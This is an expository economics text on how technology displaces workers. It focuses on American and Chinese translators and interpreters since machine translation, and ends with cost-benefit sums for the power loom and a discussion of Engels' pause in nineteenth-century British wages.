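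The effects of losing a job can last for years. The CHRO Association's *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can last years* summarises a Goldman Sachs study that used two long-running American surveys to follow more than 20,000 people over four decades. The study found that people who lost jobs to technology took longer to find work again, and that younger, educated workers in cities adjusted better. Changing occupations is easier in a city with many employers, as it was for the young women who could no longer become telephone operators.

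### Two centuries of inventions

The studies of individuals reach back only to about 1980. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) cover a much longer period by matching patents to occupations in the US census. Because the tasks in an occupation change over time, they had a language model describe each occupation's tasks for every decade from 1850 to 2010.

Liu and colleagues calculated how exposed each occupation's tasks were to technology on average, and how far that exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose one machine saves 30% of the labour in each of a job's ten tasks, while another machine does three of a second job's ten tasks completely. Average exposure is the same, but workers in the second job can spend the time they save on the seven tasks the machine can't do, and they may become more valuable to their employer. In their research on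 clerks, Autor and Thompson focus on whether the remaining tasks need expertise, whereas Liu and colleagues focus on whether enough tasks remain.

Higher average exposure reduced an occupation's employment, but concentrated exposure offset some of the loss. The results did not hold for 1880–1920, which the researchers attribute to changes in how the census defined occupations. They therefore rely mainly on the years after 1900, so their evidence is of little use for studying the first years of the Linotype.

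Over the twentieth century, technology shifted demand towards occupations that paid more, needed more education and employed more women. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), a summary of the research, includes clerical and administrative jobs among those that gained, and male-dominated jobs in manufacturing and transport among those that lost. Across the whole economy, machines reduced demand more for the kinds of work that men did, although they also eliminated some occupations held almost entirely by women, such as hand spinning, telephone operating and typing.

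Through the 1960s, occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology tended to grow, presumably because inventions such as the calculating machine made office workers more productive. Computers then began to do the cognitive work themselves, and the more exposed occupations tended to shrink. Exposure of manual tasks, which remained the most exposed overall, reduced employment throughout. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear effect, and inventions aimed at these tasks made up only about 5% of task-related patents by 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*.

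Liu and colleagues also followed age groups from one census to the next. In exposed occupations, fewer young people entered and the number of incumbents also fell, most of all among the oldest. Victorian bootmaking, by contrast, declined mostly because young people stayed away. When exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, the youngest incumbents benefited most. The researchers counted people in each age group and did not link individuals, so they can't tell whether the older workers retired, moved to other occupations or lost their jobs.

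### How AI could change the pattern

Liu and colleagues expect AI to partly reverse the twentieth-century trend. Their model predicts that over the next five to ten years demand will shift away from occupations with higher pay, more education and more women. Relative demand would fall most for jobs that need an average level of education. Because these predictions are about relative demand, manual occupations could employ a larger share of workers without gaining any jobs.

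The forecast depends heavily on which tasks AI can do. Liu and colleagues assume that it will take over cognitive tasks that require little experience. If it also takes over tasks that require long experience, senior professionals could lose much more than the model predicts. If it does only a few of the tasks in each job, demand for some white-collar workers could rise. The same research group found that from 2014 to 2023, AI reduced demand for workers in jobs where it replaced most of the tasks and increased demand where it replaced only some.

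The Swedish losses may also be a poor guide to the losses from faster change. Edin and colleagues point out that the decline they studied was fairly gradual and largely spared the most skilled occupations. They warn that machine learning could replace occupations more quickly, and that professionals might lose more because they have invested heavily in skills that are useful mainly in their own field.

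Some older professionals already seem to be leaving work earlier. The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early* reports estimates by the economist Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of the rate at which older Americans leave their jobs. Since the arrival of generative AI, the rate has risen from 8.7% to 11.1% for computer programmers and from 9.9% to 12.1% for accountants and auditors. For painters, the relative increase was only about 2%. Workers in jobs exposed to AI earn about $1,410 a week, compared with $869 for other workers. This resembles the American pattern for labour-augmenting technology, in which older and better-paid workers already in the job lost most. But exit rates do not show how many people lost their jobs and how many chose to retire, and well-paid workers are the most likely to be able to afford to retire.

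## Translators and interpreters since 2006

Google has offered free machine translation since 2006, yet the number of translators and interpreters in the United States kept rising until about 2023. It then fell by about 6% in two years, with almost all of the loss among the self-employed. Before the number of jobs fell, agencies had begun to push pay down by sending translators machine drafts to correct and paying them less per word.

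### The trade before machine translation

Translators work with written text, and interpreters with speech or sign language. Some people do both, but the skills are different. A translator can look up a term and revise a sentence several times, while an interpreter has to convey the meaning as the speaker talks or during pauses. Official statistics put both in one occupation, so growth in interpreting can hide a decline in translation.

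Much of the written work is freelance. A company typically hires an agency, which sends the text to a freelancer and pays by the word. According to *Interpreters and Translators*, an older edition of the US government's career guide, about 26% of the occupation was self-employed, and many people worked in it only sporadically. The guide projected that employment would grow much faster than average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* counted 25,410 employees, with median pay of $33,860 a year.

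Translators already used software that kept a database of earlier translations and offered the old version whenever a similar sentence came up. This saved typing, but a person had translated every sentence in the database.

### From statistical translation to language models

Researchers demonstrated translation on an IBM computer in 1954. An official American report doubted in 1966 that it would ever be practical, and funding shrank. Google's service of 2006 took a statistical approach, learning from huge numbers of texts that people had already translated. For a French sentence *f*, a typical system of this kind looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

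P(*f* | *e*) × P(*e*)

The first term is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, and it favours accurate translations. The second is the probability that anyone would write the English sentence, and it favours fluent translations. These systems built translations out of short phrases, so they often garbled long sentences.

Google began switching to neural translation in 2016. A neural network converts the whole sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation one word at a time, based on the original and the words it has already produced. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, which uses a similar network but learns from all kinds of text. Such a model can translate a long document consistently and follow instructions about tone or terminology.

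The better systems make mistakes that are harder to find. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, cites the medical translator Carol Bereuter, who found an AI translation that had changed the symbol for "micro" to "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too large. She thinks such errors are more dangerous now because the rest of the text sounds natural.

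### Post-editing and lower rates

Post-editing means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) describes how agencies introduced it for subtitles. They ran the script through translation software, sent the result to freelancers to check and improve, and cut the rate because they expected the work to go much faster. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said one big agency had offered $5 per minute of video and then $1.50 for post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

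Whether this lowers a translator's income depends on how much faster the work goes:

weekly income = rate per word × words per hour × hours of paid work

In an invented example, a translator charges 10 cents a word, translates 400 words an hour and has 30 hours of paid work a week. An agency then switches to post-editing at 5 cents a word.

| Work | Words per hour | Words per week | Weekly income |
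|---|---|---|---|
| Translation at 10 cents | 400 | 12,000 | $1,200 |
| Post-editing at 5 cents, no faster | 400 | 12,000 | $600 |
| Post-editing at 5 cents, 50% faster | 600 | 18,000 | $900 |
| Post-editing at 5 cents, twice as fast | 800 | 24,000 | $1,200 |

To earn the same as before, the translator has to work twice as fast and find twice as many words to work on. At Čermoch's rates, a subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast.

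Translators dispute how much time post-editing saves. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means reading both texts at once, which he called "two or three times harder than pure translation work". A less careful translator can work faster and earn more, so these rates encourage poor checking. Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, was more optimistic in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Understanding AI. He expected translators to translate more words an hour and thought this might raise their incomes in the long run.

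Colliander reports that translators in a project that uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles spent 1,068 hours on 119 articles, or about nine hours each. They changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, and three in four of their corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Nobody translated the same articles from scratch for comparison, so the study can't show how much time the AI saved.

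Lower rates can keep people in work while making them poorer. Lommel estimated that clients pay about 60% of the normal price for a post-edited translation. If post-editing makes translators 50% faster, clients have to buy 50% more words to keep total hours the same. That requires a price elasticity of demand of only about 0.8. The required elasticity is below 1 because the price falls by more than the labour needed, and the extra reduction comes mostly out of translators' pay.

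Demand for translation has grown, though machines have met most of the growth. Google Translate alone now handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander. Translating that much by hand would take about 19 million people working at 12,000 words a week each. Like the number of hand compositors the Linotype could in theory have replaced, that figure doesn't measure job losses, because most of Google's users would never have paid for a translation.

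### Google Translate in 695 labour markets

The most detailed study of translators' jobs is by the Oxford researchers Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey, who summarised it in *Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025). They compared 695 local labour markets across the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a mobile app. They used interest in Google Translate to measure how much people in each area relied on machine translation. Employment of translators and interpreters did worse where people relied on it more.

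Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of a lecture on the study, reports that each 1% increase in the use of machine translation reduced the growth of translator employment by about 0.7 percentage points. In an essay for the discussion forum Convoco, Frey estimates that the country added about 28,000 fewer new jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also studied pay, but they emphasize the employment result.

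The 28,000 are jobs that never came into existence, not dismissals. Official figures put the occupation at 58,400 jobs in 2010 and 78,300 in 2023, a gain of 19,900. Adding the missing 28,000 would give

78,300 + 28,000 = 106,300

so the occupation would have grown by 82% instead of 34%. That is fast, at about 4.7% a year, but not absurd. The number of employees had grown by about 6% a year between 2004 and 2018.

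Areas with high and low use of Google Translate may differ in other ways. A city with many recent immigrants probably uses the app more and also needs more interpreters, which would hide some of the harm. Employers who are cutting costs might adopt free software and also dismiss translators for unrelated reasons, which would exaggerate it. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrument, as the study of the Swing riots did with soil, and ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, such as in an occupation unrelated to languages. Both supported the main result.

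The national total is less certain than the direction of the effect. The 695 areas averaged only about 110 translators and interpreters each in 2023, so estimates for a single area are bound to be imprecise. Translators can also work for clients anywhere. If a company in Denver replaces a freelancer in Miami with software, the loss appears in Miami while the use of Google Translate appears in Denver, which would make the comparison understate the harm. A shift of work between American cities, however, would look like a loss in some of them without reducing the national total.

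In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports several objections from Gabriel Fairman, the founder of a translation software company. Fairman points out that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while most paid translation comes from large companies with long-term contracts. He also argues that agencies rarely advertise jobs because they have their own freelancers, and that the missing jobs may now be in countries such as Brazil or Vietnam.

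Fairman is right that searches are a poor measure of what companies do, but that alone would not explain why translators did worse in areas with more searches. His point about advertisements does not affect the finding on jobs. The possibility that work moved abroad is more serious, because software makes it easier to hire cheaper translators in other countries. If that happened, American translators would still have lost the work, and the study would be wrong only about who or what replaced them.

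### Other jobs that need a second language

Machine translation may also have reduced demand for people who use a second language in other jobs, such as bilingual sales clerks. Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied job advertisements and found weaker demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese in areas where people used machine translation more. Frey describes a marked slowdown, which was milder in IT and engineering.

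*Not lost in translation*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was more reassuring. It followed online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, concluded in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not cut the number of postings. The two findings are compatible, because the apps could have slowed the growth in vacancies without reducing their number. Fairman's objection also applies more strongly here. Agencies that rely on freelancers don't advertise when they have work for them, so vacancies would miss much of the decline in freelance work. The data also end three years before ChatGPT.

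### Freelance work online

Unlike official statistics, online marketplaces record individual freelance jobs. Their records show a drop in translation work after each of the two main advances in the technology.

The first came with Google's neural translation system, introduced in 2016–17. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a difference-in-differences study of the system's effect on one large freelance marketplace, finds that human translators completed fewer transactions, both in total and per translator. An earlier version, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, found a considerable drop for the languages the system covered. Google's choice of languages did not depend on whether freelancers on this marketplace were already losing work in them, so the system probably caused the drop.

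ChatGPT had a similar effect. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched freelance translators with construction designers on the same platform, 2,276 people in all, on the assumption that ChatGPT could do little of the designers' work. After ChatGPT appeared, translators accepted fewer translation jobs than the comparison implied, and their earnings from these jobs fell. The study measured earnings in logarithms, and the estimated effect was −0.353, which converts to a percentage as

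1 − e^(−0.353) ≈ 0.297

or a loss of about 30%. The estimate would be too large if construction design happened to be booming, and it leaves out anything the translators earned elsewhere.

Other platform studies also find declines. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports falls of 20% to 50% in demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. The Financial Times cites an Oxford index of online work in which the number of new translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. That figure has no comparison group, so it may include a general decline in online freelancing after the pandemic.

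Marketplaces are only one part of the trade, and an unusual one. *“Generate” the Future of Work through AI* (2023) notes that most freelancers on the platform it studied had earned nothing before ChatGPT, so they had no earnings there to lose. Jobs on these sites are also likely to be smaller and more routine than those agencies and law firms give to translators they know. A 30% loss there does not mean the whole profession lost 30%. But the Financial Times points out that many people in poorer countries had come to depend on this kind of work during the 2010s. American statistics leave them out.

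### What the official counts show

The US government's figures are harder to interpret than the platform studies because one of its two main series counts all jobs, including self-employment, and the other counts only employees. In this table, the job totals for 2010 and 2021 come from Understanding AI, and those for 2016 and 2023 come from Slator, a news service for the language industry. The other figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

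| Year | All jobs | Employees only | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | 25,410 | $33,860 |
| 2010 | 58,400 | – | – |
| 2016 | 68,200 | – | $46,120 |
| 2018 | – | 57,140 | $49,930 |
| 2021 | 69,400 | – | $49,100 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 51,560 | $57,090 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | – | $60,170 |

The number of translators and interpreters working as employees more than doubled between 2004 and 2018, a period in which Google Translate launched and then adopted neural translation. This is the best evidence against the view that free translation software quickly destroys translators' jobs. Total jobs also rose by 19% between 2010 and 2021. But the software seems to have lowered pay by 2021. Understanding AI calculates that median pay fell by 8% after inflation between 2010 and 2021.

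The latest figures show an actual fall, from 78,300 jobs in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025. Nearly all of it was in self-employment. Slator reports that 32% of the workers were self-employed in 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, its current career guide, gives 28% for 2025:

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | about 25,100 | about 20,700 | −4,400 |
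| Employees | about 53,200 | about 53,200 | 0 |

The percentages are rounded, so the fall in self-employment could be several hundred larger or smaller, and the Bureau may have changed its methods between editions. The pattern still fits the rest of the evidence. An agency can immediately stop sending work to a freelancer without dismissing anyone.

The true loss of freelance work is probably larger, since neither the unemployment rate nor the number of jobs measures hours. A freelancer who has lost half their work still counts as one self-employed translator, and people who translated only occasionally may never have appeared in the figures.

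The Financial Times, using data on employees, reports that the number of American translators has fallen markedly in five years and that their share of total employment is now almost 20% below its peak. The Bureau's survey of employers also shows the number of employed translators falling, by about 10% between 2018 and 2023, while total employment grew. But the survey is imprecise for such a small occupation. The 2018 figure alone could be off by more than 4,000 either way, so chance could explain much of the fall. The fall in share is also larger than the fall in jobs, because an occupation's share shrinks whenever employment in the rest of the economy grows faster.

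A third source shows no fall. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, which uses a large Census Bureau survey of households, gives 81,854 people in 2018 and 82,682 in 2024. The margin of error in 2024 is about 7,000 people either way, so the survey could easily miss a decline of a few thousand. The three sources leave little doubt that the earlier growth has stopped, and the number of translators and interpreters has probably begun to fall.

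The Financial Times also writes that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, but the Bureau put their median pay at $60,170 in May 2025, above the median of $50,980 for all occupations. The two comparisons probably use different averages. High earners raise the mean wage for the whole economy well above the median, so a typical translator can earn more than the median worker but less than the mean. Slator gives translators' and interpreters' mean pay as $64,950 in 2024, while the mean for all workers in Data USA's figures is $69,878.

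On the Bureau's measure too, translators' pay has slipped relative to that of all workers. Their median pay was 25% higher in 2016, 21% higher in 2024 and 18% higher in 2025. Employed translators have still done much better than freelancers. Their median pay rose by 23% between 2021 and 2025, roughly in line with consumer prices. Some of that rise may be because the lowest-paid left, as happened among bookkeeping clerks.

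### Routine text, specialist work and speech

The clearest losses are in routine text between languages that the machines handle well. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* found that standardised jobs suffered more than creative ones on the marketplace affected by Google's neural system. But translators of rare languages can lose work too. The language-learning company Duolingo turned to AI and cut the jobs of translators who had worked on some of its less popular courses, according to Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024). A client with few customers in a language may also care less about mistakes in it.

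Legal and medical translators have kept more of their work because errors in those fields can have serious consequences. Barbara Leon, a freelance legal translator in Spain, told Understanding AI that ChatGPT would translate the legal term "trust" as *confianza*, the Spanish word for confidence. She knew of 20 or 30 possible translations, depending on the law and the document. Some courts and government agencies also require an expert translator to sign off on the text, which protects the work no matter how good the software becomes.

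The evidence that creative work is safe is weaker. Peng Tianyang, who heads a school of translation in Beijing, said in 2026 that no regular publisher would print an unedited machine translation. That would protect the editor's job more than the translator's. Subtitling television shows takes a good deal of creativity, yet the agency that Čermoch described cut its rate by 70%. Whether work is safe seems to depend on how much the buyer will pay for quality, not on how creative the work is.

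Interpreters should have lost less than translators, since most of the software was for written text. The Bureau expects demand for interpreters to grow as the population becomes more diverse and as more deaf people use video relay services, in which an interpreter signs a phone call. Between 2024 and 2025, median pay rose by about 3% in hospitals and 6% in government, compared with 0.4% for the whole occupation. The employment figures fit the expectation of smaller losses less well. The published percentages imply that schools and colleges, where many of the staff presumably interpret for parents and pupils, lost about 3,000 of these jobs between 2023 and 2025, while professional services, which include translation agencies, gained about 1,800. The losses in schools have no obvious link to software, and tight budgets or lower immigration could also explain them.

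Translators' losses are less concentrated by sex or ethnicity than telephone operators' losses were. Data USA reports that 72% of American translators and interpreters are women and 44% are Hispanic. Women hold a little under half of all jobs and Hispanic workers about a fifth. If the losses fell evenly across the occupation, women's share of them would be about 1.5 times their share of all jobs, and Hispanic workers' share would be a little over 2 times theirs. The same ratio for young white American-born women among telephone operators was about 12. Contract type and text type probably predict a translator's losses better than sex or ethnicity does.

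Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and that people with less skill are taking their place. Autor and Thompson would predict this when a machine takes over the expert part of a job, because more people can do the rest and pay falls. Beginners in China have not benefited, however. *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), draws on interviews with four translators and interpreters. Beginners used to learn on cheap, simple jobs. Those jobs now consist largely of correcting AI drafts for as little as 30 or 40 yuan (about $4 to $6) per thousand characters, and they no longer lead to better work, because clients who offer it choose translators who already have years of experience.

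One of the four, who studied translation at graduate school and was good at interpreting, now works in another field and interprets only occasionally. Another still translates on the side. The founder of a small translation company did better by specialising in medicine. She charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017, though the higher rate is for demanding work that comes directly from clients. Four people are too few to represent a profession. The pandemic and the departure of foreign companies had also hurt Chinese interpreters before they lost some of their smaller jobs to AI subtitles.

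### Growing numbers in China

Industry figures from China seem to contradict the interviews. In a speech covered by Southern Metropolis Daily (樊, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*), Peng cited a national industry report that put the number of people working in translation at about 6.87 million, up 0.9% in a year.

That number is about 93 times the American one, although China has only about four times as many people. It must include many people who translate as a small part of their work, so it is a poor measure of how many can make a living from translation. According to the same industry report, the industry's output fell in 2025. If slightly more people shared a smaller total, the average translator's share fell too. Peng cautioned that the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Including them would make the industry look healthier, but most of the extra revenue would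 go to the companies, not to translators.

The Chinese report is more useful on how translators now work. Machines complete almost 30% of translation tasks without any human editing, people edit machine output for another 40% or so, and the rest are done in other ways. Nearly all professional translators (99.1%) use AI in some way, but 60% of clients still named written translation among their main needs, and 73% named in-person interpreting.

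CSA estimates that worldwide revenue from language services also grew, by 23% after inflation between 2012 and 2022. Frey gives a smaller increase for the American industry, about 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. Unless those figures are already adjusted for inflation, revenue grew more slowly than prices. Revenue includes what agencies keep, so it can grow while rates for translators fall.

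### Translators' prospects in late 2026

Surveys of translators have begun to record losses from AI as well as fears. In a 2024 survey cited by Frey, more than 75% of translators expected generative AI to reduce their incomes. In a survey by the Swedish union DIK, reported by Colliander, 36% said AI had already made it harder to get work, and 46% said it was pushing pay down. One in three had changed career or was thinking about it. Translators who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, and they can't always tell whether AI was the reason. The Swedish employers' organisation Almega, which has no obvious interest in exaggerating the losses, also sees signs that demand has fallen, though it calls the evidence anecdotal.

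Training has also begun to shrink. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the best-known schools for translators and interpreters, announced in 2025 that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in the summer of 2027. Many people in the profession blamed AI, although a school can close for other financial reasons. If fewer people train, the number of translators will fall without dismissals as those who retire or leave are not replaced, and in twenty years there could be too few experienced people to check legal and medical texts.

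The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects slight growth, from 73,900 jobs in 2025 to 75,400 in 2035. It forecasts about 6,000 openings a year, down from 7,500 in its April 2025 forecast, mostly to replace people who leave. It attributes the growth mainly to a more diverse population, globalisation, and military and security needs. It also doubts that software can take over many of these jobs completely, because it considers a human translator's work still usually better. The April 2025 edition, which Slator quoted, gave the same reason in the same words, though the software has improved considerably since then.

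The Bureau's past forecasts for this occupation have been too high. In 2017, Slator reported that the Bureau expected employment to grow 18% in ten years, to 80,300 jobs by 2026. By 2025, employment had grown only 8%. The Bureau's forecast also combines translators with interpreters, so it could prove right even if written translation declines sharply.

Post-editing jobs may not last as long as translation jobs did. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to publish machine translations without paying anyone to check them. John Zimmerman, whose organisation runs the Wikipedia project, calls this a real temptation throughout the industry and thinks it is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists. He concluded from his own figures that encyclopedia articles still need a human editor.

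## Whether the wider gains outweighed the losses

The software that has cut translators' rates also lets anyone read a foreign web page for free. Economists add up gains and losses like these to judge whether a technology did more good than harm. Most of the machines that displaced workers over the past 250 years would probably show a net gain, but the result can depend on which years and which people are counted.

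### What the Kaldor–Hicks test adds up

Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, the winners only need to be able to compensate the losers. For a machine that displaces workers, the sum over a stated period is

net gain = buyers' savings + new profits and wages − losers' lost earnings

Profits and wages count as gains only if they exceed what the same people would have earned otherwise. If a mill worker could have earned as much in another job, her wage adds nothing to the total gain.

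Suppose a machine saves a million households £3 a year each and costs 10,000 workers £100 a year each. The households gain £3 million and the workers lose £1 million, so the machine passes a test that compares total gains with total losses, even if the workers receive no compensation. The test treats every pound as equally valuable, but a household might hardly notice £3, while £100 could be most of a worker's income. Few winners have ever compensated the losers, though from 1960 the employers of West Coast dockworkers shared part of their savings with them.

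### A rough sum for cotton cloth

Cotton is a good test case because prices survive for each stage of production. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution* gives the inflation-adjusted price of a standard piece of printing cloth. Here "spinning" is the price of the yarn minus the price of the raw cotton, and "weaving" is the price of the cloth minus the price of the yarn.

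| Shillings per piece | 1782–85 | 1816–20 | 1826–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 11.4 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Spinning | 31.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Weaving | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole piece | 49.0 | 16.7 | 9.8 |

Weaving became cheaper only in the 1820s, when power looms began to spread. The sum for that decade needs several assumptions:

- **Output.** A nineteenth-century estimate puts English production of cotton goods at 80.6 million pounds a year around 1820 and 143.2 million around 1830. If all of it had been cloth like Allen's standard piece, which weighed 4.63 pounds, that would be 17.4 million and 30.9 million pieces.
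- **Buyers.** They saved 3.4 shillings (7.9 − 4.5) on the average of those two quantities, about 24.2 million pieces. Using the full quantity for 1830 would overstate the gain, because people who bought only once the price had fallen valued the cloth at less than the old price.
- **Profits.** There were no new profits. Harley found no sign of lasting exceptional profits after the 1780s, though his evidence comes from three successful firms and stops in the 1810s.
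- **Mill wages.** Power-loom weavers could have earned as much elsewhere.
- **Hand weavers.** All 240,000 lost 24d a week, the fall in average pay from 99d to 75d, for 50 weeks a year.

By 1830, then,

buyers' gain = 24.2 million × 3.4 shillings ≈ £4.1 million a year

weavers' loss = 240,000 × 24d × 50 = £1.2 million a year

which leaves a net gain of £2.9 million a year. About £1.2 million of the buyers' gain was money that weavers no longer received. That part was a transfer from weavers to buyers, and it cancels out of the total.

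If gains and losses both grew steadily from zero in 1820, buyers gained about £20 million over the ten years and weavers lost about £6 million. Compensating the weavers in full would therefore have cost less than a third of the £20 million that Parliament voted to pay West Indian slave owners in the 1830s.

Other reasonable choices give quite different answers:

| Comparison (£ million a year at the end date) | Buyers' gain | Weavers' loss | Balance |
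|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 to 1830 | 4.1 | 1.2 | +2.9 |
| The same, with a lower starting price | 2.8 | 1.2 | +1.6 |
| The same, counting only British buyers | 2.1 | 1.2 | +0.9 |
| 1806 to 1830 | 4.5 | 4.9 | −0.4 |
| 1820 to the mid-1840s | 7.9 | 4.3 | +3.6 |

The lower starting price, 6.8 shillings, is what weaving cost in 1821–25. Harley thinks 6 to 7 shillings was normal and higher prices reflected a boom, so starting from 7.9 shillings probably overstates the power loom's effect.

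If half of the cloth went abroad, counting only British buyers leaves out half of the gain but none of the loss. A worldwide calculation would include the foreign buyers, but it would also have to include the weavers around Dacca who lost their trade.

Starting the calculation in 1806 turns the balance slightly negative, because it compares the poverty of 1830 with the weavers' best years. This version counts the 184,000 people who were already weaving in 1806, adjusts their pay for inflation, estimates output from their number, and uses the weaving cost of 1801–05. The result suggests that these weavers lost about as much as buyers gained from cheaper weaving. It doesn't show that the losses from the power loom outweighed the gains, because much of the fall in pay came before power looms were common.

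The sum for the mid-1840s deliberately overstates the loss and understates the gain. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts the number of hand weavers left by 1850 at only 43,000. The sum counts all the others from 1820 as earning nothing, although many had moved to the mills and many had died. It also keeps the saving at 3.4 shillings per piece, although looms kept getting faster. The gain is still nearly twice the loss, mainly because output had more than quadrupled since 1820.

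Starting the comparison in the 1780s would add both the hand spinners' losses and by far the largest saving, the 29 shillings a piece saved in spinning. Even on only 5 million pieces a year, about a sixth of output in 1830, that saving comes to more than £7 million a year. If 700,000 spinners each lost 15d a week, roughly what the Essex accounts imply, they lost about £3 million a year in the same prices. On that basis, the gains from cotton easily exceeded the losses, even when the losses include those of the many women who had spun wool or flax.

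These totals would have meant little to a weaver who was 40 in 1820 and might not live to see the 1840s. An IMF article (2025) makes a similar point about the whole Industrial Revolution, which looks much bleaker decade by decade than over centuries.

### Engels' pause

British workers' living standards hardly improved for several decades, although cheaper cloth ought to have made workers in general better off. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English factory towns and accused industrialists of growing rich on it. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

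Allen explains both periods with the same model. New technology made capital such as mills and machines more valuable while it was still scarce, so the rate of profit roughly doubled and labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. Capitalists saved much of their profit and invested it. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise as fast as output per worker. In this account, the decades of poor wage growth helped to fund the investment that later raised wages, although the workers who lived through those decades were mostly not the ones who benefited.

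Acemoglu and Johnson are less confident that wages eventually catch up. They argue that automation raises wages only if it creates new tasks for workers or leads to enough extra hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise if workers lack the power to demand a share of the gains.

Crafts used newer estimates of national output and found a much smaller gap. Allen's 46%, he calculates, should have been 39% even by Allen's own method, and the wage figure rises from 12% to 18% with the cost-of-living index that Allen himself had built. The larger disagreement is about which prices to use. These are Crafts's figures, with 1770 as 100:

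| Year | Output per worker | Wages adjusted for the cost of living | Wages adjusted for the price of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

The cost of living depends on the prices of what workers bought, above all food, while the price of British output depends on what their employers sold, including a lot of cotton cloth that was getting cheaper every year. Even if an employer paid workers the same share of his sales as before, their wages might still buy little more bread.

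To see whether profits grew at workers' expense, the right comparison is with the price of output, because

labour's share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Crafts starts from a share of 55.8% in 1800. For 1840 that gives

55.8% × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) ≈ 59.2%

so labour's share rose slightly. With the cost-of-living column instead, the same calculation gives 51.3%, an apparent fall. Profits did take a larger share of national income, 31% in 1860 compared with 17% in 1770, but on these figures the increase came at the expense of landowners.

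Allen anticipated part of this objection. He also calculated the shares without adjusting for prices and still found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he relied on older estimates of national income. In later work, which Crafts cites, Allen estimated labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence that capitalists took a growing share from workers now looks weak.

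The evidence that living standards stagnated is much stronger. Even in Crafts's decade-by-decade table, wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830. Other wage series show larger gains. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) used payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked, and concluded that series based on day wages understate incomes in this period. Crafts reports that their series rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840, but sees no good reason to prefer their wage data.

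### War, food prices and population

If wages kept up with the price of what workers made, there must be another reason why those wages bought so little. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) blames war and high tariffs on imported grain, and concludes that the villains were "politicians, not machines". It adds that wages grew at least as fast during the pause as in the half-century before.

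Allen knew that wars, bad harvests and tariffs had been offered as explanations for the stagnation, but he set them aside because his model could reproduce it without them. That is a weak reason to dismiss them, since a model can fit the wage figures and still leave out a cause. High food prices certainly reduced what a wage could buy.

Population growth probably held wages down too. Crafts estimates that before the Industrial Revolution, the British economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year. In earlier times that would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by about 12%. By this reasoning technology was already helping workers in general, though not by much, because the famous inventions took a long time to affect the whole economy. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage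 points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830.

High food prices cannot explain the fall in hand weavers' real earnings, since other workers paid the same prices. According to Allen's figures for Lancashire after 1770, building labourers' real earnings rose steadily and farm labourers' changed little, while hand weavers' rose sharply and then collapsed.

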